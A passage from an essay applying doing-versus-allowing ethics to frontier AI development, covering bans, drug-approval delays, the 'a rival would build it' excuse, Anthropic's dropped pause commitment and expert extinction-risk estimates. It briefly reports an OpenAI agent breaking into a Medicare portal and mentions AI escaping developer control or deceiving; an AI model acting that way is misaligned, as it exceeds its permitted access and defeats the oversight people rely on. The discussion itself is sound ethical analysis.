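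Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call these cases enabling. Foot classed enabling as a way of allowing harm, but they treat it as a separate category. In their view, a person enables harm if her action is relevant to it but no complete causal process runs from the action to the harm. They hold that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. Experiments that Barry helped to run suggest that ordinary people also treat enabling as a separate category.

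Their ranking fits the ban well. The government's act leaves the patient without a cure, but the disease starts the process that kills the patient. So the government needs a better reason than it would need for not funding the research, but a weaker one than it would need for poisoning the same number of people. The ranking fits the grant less well. Cancelling a grant is an act, so it seems to enable harm, while rejecting the application a year earlier would only have allowed it. A cautious government could avoid the stricter standard by never promising money to anyone, but patients would be no better off.

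The table applies each account to the patient, on the assumption that the model would have led to a cure and that the cure counts as aid even though nobody has found it yet.

| Account | Laboratory declines to build | Government bans the model | Government withdraws a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Allows harm | Does harm | Allows harm |
| Hanser | Allows harm | Prevents a rescue; worse than allowing | Prevents a rescue; no worse than allowing |
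| Hall | Allows harm | Denies a resource; depends on who has a right to the model | Denies a resource, but one the government has a strong claim to |
| Barry and Øverland | Allows harm | Enables harm | Enables harm |
| Quinn | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Rickless | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |

Barnett's opponent grouped an agency that refuses a grant with people who block research by force. McMahan, Hanser and probably Hall would distinguish the two, because the agency withholds its own money while a ban stops others from using theirs. Barnett's comparison with the gunman holds up better on these accounts, but only if the laboratory is like a surgeon with a patient on the table.

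### Can a cure that nobody has found be a barrier?

The net was already under the person who had jumped when the enemy took it away. The money for the village wasn't helping anyone yet, but it was in the man's account and the accountant was about to send it. A cure that might come from a model nobody has trained is much further off. Unless people did more work, the model would do nothing to stop the disease.

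One response is to count any aid that would have arrived in time as a rescue, but then a great many people block rescues. A father who talks his daughter out of studying chemistry may be keeping a cure from thousands of strangers. So may an official who refuses a biologist a visa, or a town that won't let a company build a laboratory. Few people would put any of them in the same category as the man who holds back a swimmer.

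The opposite response, counting only aid that already exists, is too strict. It would excuse someone who burned down a vaccine factory the night before it was due to make its first doses. No dose existed yet, but the arsonist surely did something to the people who were going to receive one.

The resemblance between a ban and taking away the net seems to be a matter of degree. It is strongest if doctors are already treating patients with the model and must stop. It is a little weaker if the model has identified a drug that works in trials and the ban prevents the laboratory from finishing the work. It is weak if the model exists but nobody has used it for medicine, and weaker still if the laboratory has only planned a training run. In each successive case, more people have to make decisions before any patient gets better. Chemists have to make the compound, volunteers have to try it and a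 company has to think it worth selling. Some of them might fail, or might succeed without the model.

A ban can kill patients even if nobody can name them in advance, just as nobody can name the people who will die on the roads next year. If AI would speed up medicine in general, some people would almost certainly die because of a long ban, and that is enough for Barnett's argument. The further off a cure is, the less confidently anyone can say that the ban blocked a rescue, and so the less the ban's supporters have to answer for beyond the expected number of deaths. This also gives them a reason to act early, before patients depend on the systems they want to stop. Bostrom advises the opposite, because he thinks a pause does the most for safety once a system exists. A late pause may make the system safer, but it is also more likely to take a treatment away from someone who was about to receive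 it.

### The price of slow drug approval

Governments already delay treatments to prevent harm. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and works. Patients who would have benefited can die during the wait. Even Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, once complained that people give too little weight to "the many silent deaths of regulation" compared with the few visible deaths that come from not regulating.

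Dale Gieringer tried to count both kinds in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), an article in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner:

- He estimated that the extra caution spared Americans about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.
- He estimated that the delay cost between 21,000 and 120,000 lives per decade.

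Even in the comparison most favourable to the FDA, deaths caused by delay outnumber the casualties it prevented by about two to one (21,000 against 10,000). In the least favourable, the ratio is 24 to one (120,000 against 5,000).

The best-known case of harm from allowing a drug too soon is thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of its safety, and the agency later counted only 17 affected children in the United States.

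Gieringer's figures are rough, and they compare a slow regulator with faster ones, not with having no regulator. They also can't include dangerous drugs that companies never tried to sell because they expected the FDA to refuse. But later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that this change saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found unsafe may have taken away at most 56,000. By these estimates, patients gained at least two and a half times as much as they lost, while the FDA still tested every drug.

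These numbers support Barnett's claim that delay can kill on a large scale and that a regulator may not notice. They also pose a problem for anyone who uses McMahan's test to argue against an AI ban. The drug company provides the drug and the FDA blocks it, so if the test applies, the FDA does harm to every patient who would have lived with an earlier approval. Yet hardly anyone thinks a reviewer who asks for another trial needs the kind of justification that killing those patients would require.

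A drug reviewer has a good defence for delaying approval if she doesn't yet know whether the drug would save lives. When Kelsey held up thalidomide, she was doing the same thing as a reviewer who holds up a drug that turns out to save lives. In hindsight, her delay looks like protection and the other looks like blocking a rescue, but a reviewer has to decide before the evidence distinguishes the two cases. This defence justifies only as much delay as gathering the evidence requires. It wouldn't excuse an agency that left a complete application unread for a year, and it would give little support to an AI ban under which nobody was trying to find out whether the models were safe.

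### When the rescuer may run someone over

The people a drug endangers are usually the people it might help. A patient with a fatal cancer can read about the side effects of an experimental drug and decide to risk them. Thalidomide was different because mothers took the drug and their children were injured. Frontier AI is like thalidomide in this respect, but on a much larger scale. A system that finds a treatment for one person may also help an attacker or escape its developer's control, endangering people who never used it and have nothing to gain from the treatment.

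The averages from drug approval are a poor guide to frontier AI. In Gieringer's figures, faster approval saved enough lives to make up for even the worst drug disasters. Doctors could also stop prescribing thalidomide once they knew it caused birth defects, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have copied. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it would kill everyone, and no later gains could make up for that.

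Suppose a police officer stops the jeep in Foot's second rescue case, where a party on its way to save five people from drowning would have to drive over a man on the road. The five drown, but the party wasn't entitled to save them that way, so the five have little ground for complaint against the officer. Similarly, if a laboratory isn't entitled to release a model because of what the model would do to bystanders, a government that stops the release doesn't wrong a patient, even if the patient dies waiting for a cure.

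The jeep will certainly kill the man on the road, whereas a model may hurt nobody. Barnett thinks the risk is small enough that the laboratory is entitled to take it. If he is right, the officer has stopped a permissible rescue, and the patient's complaint applies again. Barnett's surgeon example is persuasive partly because the operation endangers only the person being operated on. The same is true of the surgery in Bostrom's comparison, unless that person stands for all of humanity.

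How much patients lose under a ban also depends on whether developers can find cures without building dangerous systems. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without building systems that are both autonomous and generally intelligent. If that is right, a government could ban those systems and still allow specialised medical models, and a ban that covered both would block cures that endanger no one. If only a general system can find the cures in time, patients need the release of the same system that endangers other people, and no wording of the ban can protect both groups.

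## Whether a developer does harm if a rival would have built the same system

A developer can admit that its system might kill bystanders and still argue that holding back wouldn't protect them, because a rival would soon build something just as dangerous. If the rival is less careful, holding back might leave the bystanders worse off.

### The case for a careful laboratory

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes this argument in its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It concludes that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, everyone could end up in more danger. The least careful companies would then determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to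 prepare for.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the same case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denied that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, so when many of them can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal which ones do and how.

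Anthropic's argument for building frontier AI is better than the excuse that somebody else would have built it anyway. A careless laboratory could use that excuse as long as its rivals were equally careless. Anthropic has to show that its rivals would do worse and that its presence reduces the total danger.

### Franz, Hans and the two assassins

Some philosophers have proposed a counterfactual test, on which a person does harm if the harm would not have occurred had that person never existed, and merely allows it if it would have occurred anyway. The test gives the right answer in simple cases. Someone who pushes a man's head under water does harm, because the man would have lived had the attacker never existed, while a stranger who watches a man drown merely allows harm, because the man would have died anyway. If a rival would have released the same model, a laboratory could use the test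 to argue that it merely allowed the deaths.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several cases in which the test fails. In one case, from Kagan, a new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. So the test implies that the king killed his brother, although the king only let him die.

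Another way to distinguish doing harm from allowing it is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been absent. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected to this test with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, but he plainly killed the victim. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not make what Franz did any less wrong.

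The excuse also has the absurd consequence that a man could die under torture without anyone having killed him. If Franz could use it, so could Hans on a day when Hans did the torturing and Franz was available to replace him. Similarly, if three laboratories were each ready to release the same deadly model, whichever released it could say that another would have done so.

Howard-Snyder raised a second case against Bennett's account, on which a person does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor dead. Another assassin, Baxter, is watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Most of the things Sassan could have done would still have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's account seems to imply that Sassan let Victor die. But Sassan fired the bullet that killed him.

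Bennett replied that the harm is Victor's death at that moment, since Baxter would have taken a little longer. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter has a faster gun and Victor dies at exactly the same time either way, yet Sassan still seems to kill him. Bennett's reply is more useful for AI, because rivals are rarely ready at the same moment. If the next laboratory is a month behind, a release today takes a month of life from anyone the model kills. It also leaves people a month less to prepare a defence or pass a law.

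Other accounts of doing harm give little support to the excuse that a rival would have built the same system. Foot, Quinn and Woollard all classify behaviour by how it leads to the harm, not by whether someone else would have caused the harm anyway. Kamm does compare an act with what would happen if the agent did not intervene, but she makes an exception for cases in which something else would have been enough to cause the harm. So a rival can reduce the difference a release makes, perhaps to nothing, but the release is still an act rather than an omission.

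### What a worse rival changes

A rival may still affect whether the release is justified. Suppose Hans would have tortured two prisoners to death, and Franz takes his shift so that only one dies. Franz still kills, but saving the other prisoner gives him a reason he lacked before. That reason may not be good enough, just as saving five people from a riot did not justify Foot's judge in having an innocent person executed.

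The careful laboratory has a stronger case than the judge in one respect. The judge would kill one person to save five others, but the laboratory endangers the same people its rival would endanger. If the rival's system would give everyone a 60% chance of death and the laboratory's would give them a 50% chance, each person has a reason to prefer the laboratory's. This is a serious answer to someone who thinks the duty not to harm settles the matter. But people would prefer that neither system be built, so the answer works only if the rival will build its system otherwise, and if the laboratory's system replaces the rival's instead of adding to the danger.

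### When building is the better choice

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, used similar numbers in a 2026 essay. He imagined two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence:

- If your country builds it and the other doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, your country shapes the world that follows.
- If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the other country shapes the world if humanity survives.
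- If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the world that follows is somewhere between the two.

If the other country is certain to rush, building lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50%. If it is certain to wait, building raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Otherwise, the answer depends on the probability p that the other country will rush if yours holds back. The risk from holding back is then 60p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 50p, in per cent. This risk is above 50% only when p is above 80%. If p is 70%, for example, the risk from holding back is 45%, so holding back is still safer than building. A developer therefore can't justify building just by saying that its rival will probably build.

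This calculation counts only extinction, but people also care about who is in charge afterwards. In the next table, survival is worth 100 if your country shapes the world and less if the other country does. The table assumes that a world in which neither country rushes is worth the average of those two values, and that extinction is worth nothing.

| Value of a world the other country shapes | Building is better if the chance that it will rush is above |
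|---|---|
| 100 | 80% |
| 75 | 59% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 25 | 14% |
| 10 | Building is always better |

The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. A government that thinks life under its rival would be little better than extinction will therefore race even if its rival does not. Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. The higher rows resemble a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will go after a hare if he expects the other to leave. Similarly, each country wants to wait if the other waits, and to rush if the other rushes.

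In a stag hunt, predictions can come true because people believe them. A company that tells everyone its competitors will never slow down gives those competitors a reason to keep going. If the company helped cause a rival's behaviour, that behaviour is a poor excuse for its own. Carlsmith admits, however, that some developers may not believe in the danger at all and will rush whatever anyone else does.

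The example also assumes that whoever builds first prevents the other from building, but several frontier models now compete at once. If both countries built superintelligence, with the same risks as before and independent failures, the chance that at least one system would kill everyone would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%, compared with 60% if only the rival built. A laboratory can therefore be more careful than its rival and still make everyone less safe. The second system would add much less risk if the same flaws would make both fail. Carlsmith accepts that a second developer can add to the risk, and that this could make waiting the only rational choice for both.

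### Joining a laboratory and dropping out

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained why he was taking a job at Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justified developing superintelligence at such a risk. In his view, "the only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that somebody else will develop it anyway.

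He nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study frontier models for dangerous behaviour, share its safety research and support sensible regulation. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He conceded that this comparison could be misleading, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist.

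Comparing the world with and without a company is a reasonable way to estimate how much good the company does. But if the company's model killed people, the comparison couldn't show that the company had merely allowed those deaths. Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody.

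In a footnote, Carlsmith separated whether a job has good results from whether it is permissible to take it. On the second question, he relied mainly on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at AI companies. One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not joining Anthropic. Another answered that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and replies differently. Carlsmith's job may be easier to defend than the company's decision to build, because someone who makes Claude safer could be reducing a danger that others are creating. But his work also helps Anthropic make a product people want.

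Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In his 2026 essay, he gives several reasons a developer might stop even if stopping meant falling behind. It might think the risks of going on are too high, want to ease the pressure on others, or want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. It might decide that "you yourself destroying humanity is not acceptable", even if somebody else will do it anyway.

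The last reason comes directly from the duty not to harm. A consequentialist will find it hard to accept, because a developer that drops out when its rival is certain to rush leaves everyone facing a 60% risk instead of 50%. But a developer that builds for this reason is relying on its own estimate that it is safer than the rival. If it has the two figures the wrong way round, building raises the risk. A firm rule against taking part would protect people from that mistake, though it would also rule out building when the developer was right.

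### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once committed to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

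The company dropped it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an announcement the same day:

- It had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous.
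- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company didn't feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes the interview in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

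Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will match them, and delay if necessary. It also set rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust must approve the decision. Anthropic must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

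These rules are more honest about replaceability than the simple excuse is, because they also require the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. But much depends on the word "unavoidably". If three laboratories adopted the same policy and none had a clear lead, each could regard the danger from the other two as unavoidable, and none would have to stop. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a similar vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

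In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection would be fair even if the new policy were better. Anthropic's original promise was valuable because it applied when competitors were rushing, which is also when it would be hardest to keep.

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center cited Anthropic's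 abandoned commitment to pause and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories don't share a theory about who does harm. They include McMahan, the philosopher who devised the safety net cases, and Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement also doesn't address what would happen if Anthropic stopped, so it doesn't refute the company's main argument. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, identified a weakness in that argument when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic's leaders have to judge whether they are safer than their rivals, and they have much to gain from deciding that they are.

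In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he was sure that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". Howard-Snyder's assassin, Sassan, had a similar option. He knew that he could shoot Baxter instead of Victor, so he could hardly treat Baxter's actions as beyond his control. A laboratory can support laws that would bind its rivals along with itself, and Amodei's proposals to slow the whole industry are an attempt to do this. If the Center is right about the lobbying, however, Anthropic has also helped to preserve the conditions it uses to justify building.

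### After a dangerous model is out

A careful laboratory may still release a model and discover afterwards that it can kill people. The philosophers Jason Hanna and Ingmar Persson have studied cases in which someone must decide whether to stop the effects of her own earlier act. In one, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and a man will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. Hanna points out that by staying silent, the woman would fail to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, but she wouldn't commit a second killing.

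Hanna uses two comparisons to show that this is neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing. Suppose the woman can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Someone who had poisoned nobody should normally save the five, but it seems that she must warn the man. So her silence would be harder to justify than merely letting someone die. Suppose instead that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain road. If staying silent counted as killing the five, she would be choosing between killing five and killing one, and should drive on, but it seems that she must not.

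Persson doubts that anyone can justify these verdicts. The first gives a person's own wrongs more importance than everyone else's, which he finds self-indulgent. The second gives special importance to what a person does now, which he finds mysterious. He would have a similar objection about self-indulgence to a developer that drops out of the race only to avoid doing wrong itself. That objection is less convincing in the teapot case, where the woman's concern for her own past act leads her to save someone rather than stand aside.

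If Hanna is right, a laboratory that has published the weights of a dangerous model must do what it can about that model before it turns to other good work. Working on a medical system that would save more people wouldn't excuse a delay. But the laboratory couldn't release a second dangerous system to track down copies of the first if the release would kill other bystanders. The case is simpler when the model still runs on the laboratory's own servers, because the laboratory is still supplying the answers or actions that do the damage. Leaving the model on then looks more like continuing to do harm than like failing to undo it.

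The philosopher Charlotte Unruh argues that such cases are common, and gives the example of people deciding whether to limit climate change caused by their own past emissions. OpenAI faced a milder case after its agent broke into the Medicare portal. The company took at least four weeks after documenting the breach to tell the Australian agency. A warning could have saved the man with the tea. A warning to the agency couldn't undo the intrusion, but an earlier one could have helped it protect its server sooner. OpenAI had a stronger duty to give that warning than a stranger who noticed the same weakness, and it had no reason to think that a rival would give it instead.

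## Whether exposing people to a risk counts as harming them

OpenAI's agent had already carried out the Medicare breach when OpenAI told the Australian agency about it, but supporters of restriction worry mainly about deaths that may never happen. Their argument therefore depends on the premise that imposing a serious risk of harm requires the same kind of justification as doing the harm. A developer may fairly ask why, when there may never be a victim.

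### When the outcome is uncertain

If the harm occurs, the earlier uncertainty doesn't change who did it. The poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing still killed her victim. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) describe a case closer to AI. An illusionist shows his audience an opaque box containing a machine with millions of mechanisms. He doesn't know how it works, but he knows that if a volunteer presses the button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. A volunteer who presses the button kills that person, even though nobody can trace how. So the fact that nobody understands what goes on inside a model doesn't show that its developer merely allowed a death.

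It is harder to say whether a poisoner has harmed the victim if the poison fails and the victim never finds out. Maheshwari (2024), citing Thomson, contrasts such cases with "impure risking", in which the risk materialises. Some philosophers think that a risk is itself a harm. If they are right, a laboratory that releases a dangerous model harms everyone alive at the time, even if the model never does any damage. This is hard to accept, because most people would lose nothing they could notice.

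The case against builders doesn't need the claim that exposing people to a risk harms them. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* notes the philosopher David McCarthy's argument that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if they harmed nobody. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something he had no right to do.

### Rights against risk

McCarthy also thinks that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, has tried to explain what such a right would protect. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. A hiker who never steps on the trap suffers no injury, but she has lost a safe route, and with it some control over her own life. The loss would be greater with a system that might kill everyone, because no one could avoid that risk the way a hiker who hears about the trap can take another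 path.

A right against every risk would forbid too much. *Risk Ethics* observes that most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion, since otherwise nobody could drive. It is hard to determine where the line falls using standard moral theories. Perhaps a careful driver infringes the pedestrian's right but may do so if he is ready to compensate her for an injury. This doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) also considers the rights of the person who imposes the risk. Developers have rights too, but most people would find it much harder to live without cars than a company would to go without its next model.

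MacAskill and Mogensen follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in replacing the line with a calculation. They rank outcomes by how strongly moral reasons favour or oppose them, so killing one person ranks below letting one die, and then weight each outcome by its probability. A 1% chance of killing someone counts a hundredth as much as certainly killing them. Uncertainty weakens the reason against building, but that reason is still a reason against doing harm, so it is harder to outweigh than a reason to help.

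They also explain why a fixed cut-off won't work. Suppose people may ignore any danger below a certain probability, and pressing a button has slightly less than that chance of killing one person. If someone about to press it learns that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability, he clearly needs to think again, even though the probability is still below the cut-off. So when a disaster could kill everybody, a developer can't justify the risk just by saying that its probability is small.

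### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but thinks it can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition. Drivers endanger one another under the same rules, and most of the pedestrians they endanger also ride in cars or eat food that came by lorry.

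Frontier AI might meet the condition about advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a forecast that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of immediate death shortens life by 0.4 years on average. If that person could expect anything close to the full ten years in return, taking the risk would be to their advantage.

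Hansson's equity condition is harder to meet, because a few companies create the danger and the people they endanger impose nothing comparable on them. A farmer in a poor country faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, but gets none of the profit and may wait much longer for the medicines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The 272 experts they surveyed thought that AI users and the public were most vulnerable to the risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. Developers could make the exchange fairer by sharing profits or guaranteeing access to medicines, so the condition may rule out the present terms without ruling out the technology.

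Exposing people to a risk may not be justified even if it benefits everyone on balance. Kamm imagines a community considering buying an ambulance with an AI that prevents it from stopping for someone in its way if running him over would save a greater number of patients. Since everyone is equally likely to walk on the roads and equally likely to need a hospital, the ambulance could improve everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the community to use it, for the same reason that it would be wrong for Foot's rescuers to drive over the man on the road.

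Their verdict is plausible, but cities already let ambulances speed, knowing that one will occasionally hit somebody. Kamm's case seems worse because the driver could avoid the person ahead but carries on. An AI model that killed people through an unforeseen fault would be more like the ordinary speeding ambulance, though it would put far more people at risk.

### What consent could mean when everyone is exposed

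Consent can make even an unequal risk permissible, as when a stuntman agrees to jump from a roof for somebody else's film. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes individual risks, such as eating too much saturated fat, from societal ones, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants. Societal risks are less freely chosen and tend to be imposed by others. Frontier AI is a societal risk that people cannot avoid by moving elsewhere.

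Nobody could obtain everyone's actual consent to building frontier AI. Babies can't give it, many adults have never heard of superintelligence, and one refusal would stop the project. Requiring everyone's consent would also forbid power stations, and it would forbid a ban on AI as soon as one developer objected. So people who complain that the laboratories never asked them must have some weaker kind of consent in mind.

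Consent to the risk is hard to define as what informed and reasonable people would agree to, because informed people disagree widely about the danger. Someone who puts it at 1% would accept terms that someone who puts it at 50% would refuse. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to consent either, because a person who stopped using one would be in just as much danger from superintelligence.

A vote is a more promising way to obtain consent. Legislatures approve airports and chemical plants over the objections of people who live nearby, and most citizens accept their authority to do so. But the US Congress has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans, so only an international agreement could come close to consent from everyone.

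Opinion polls are a poor substitute for consent. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk, but people can see a risk and still want to take it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That is closer to a refusal, and these researchers know the technology, but they have no mandate to speak for everyone else.

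### Eighty-two million expected deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 82 million expected deaths. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 16 months. A consequentialist who counted only deaths could therefore accept the 1% gamble if it ended all death more than 16 months sooner. Someone who believes in a duty not to harm would require a larger benefit. If killing one person counted as much as letting ten die (a figure chosen only for illustration), the gamble would have to end death about 13 years sooner.

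An expected toll of 82 million deaths averages over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. Many people would think this gamble worse than the certain loss of 82 million people, because extinction also means that there will be no later generations. The risk also builds up if developers take it repeatedly. If 20 releases each carried an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that one of them would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

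Regulators of other dangerous technologies accept only much smaller risks. American and European aviation authorities generally accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. They assume that an aircraft might have a hundred possible failures of this kind, for a combined probability of about one in 10 million per hour. A passenger would have to spend 100,000 hours in the air, or more than 11 years, to face a 1% chance of being killed by one of them.

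The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar goal for people who live near a reactor. Their chance of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in other accidents. Americans have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the reactor may add at most about 1 in 2 million a year. A 1% chance of extinction spread over ten years would add about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is some 2,000 times as much, and it would apply to everyone, wherever they live.

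Engineers can estimate how often a valve or an engine fails by testing it and keeping records, but nobody has records of superintelligences. Estimates of the risk from AI are therefore opinions, and the true risk could be far lower or far higher than 1%.

### What experts estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which a panel of experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows their median estimates.

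| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of today's population is 820 million people, so a 10% chance of such a catastrophe means at least 82 million expected deaths, as many as a 1% chance of killing everyone. Even the 2% figure means at least 16 million. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public's figure was 35%.

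Saeri and colleagues report higher probabilities over a shorter period. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. The highest published figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. With practical precautions, the chance still exceeded 10% for five kinds of risk. But a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anybody. The figures therefore can't replace the 1% in the calculation of expected deaths.

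Estimates of the chance of extinction itself also vary. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of researchers gives a median estimate of 5% for something like human extinction, and 10% on one version of the question. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

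These disagreements matter less to the question of permission than to Bostrom's choice of a launch date. Even a tenth of the panel's lowest figure for 2100 is a risk of 0.2%, much larger than regulators would let an aircraft or a reactor impose on people. Only someone very confident that frontier AI is safe would estimate its risk to be within those limits, and few of the surveyed experts seem that confident.

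### A forbidden trip to the supermarket

If the duty not to harm covers small risks, it may forbid nearly everything. MacAskill and Mogensen argue this with the example of someone who drives to the supermarket for milk:

1. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can determine which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so the drive may lead to the birth of a different person.
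2. That person will affect others, including when they have children, so the effects spread. Some of the new people will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened.
3. The drive will also prevent accidents, and nobody has any reason to expect more deaths caused than deaths prevented.
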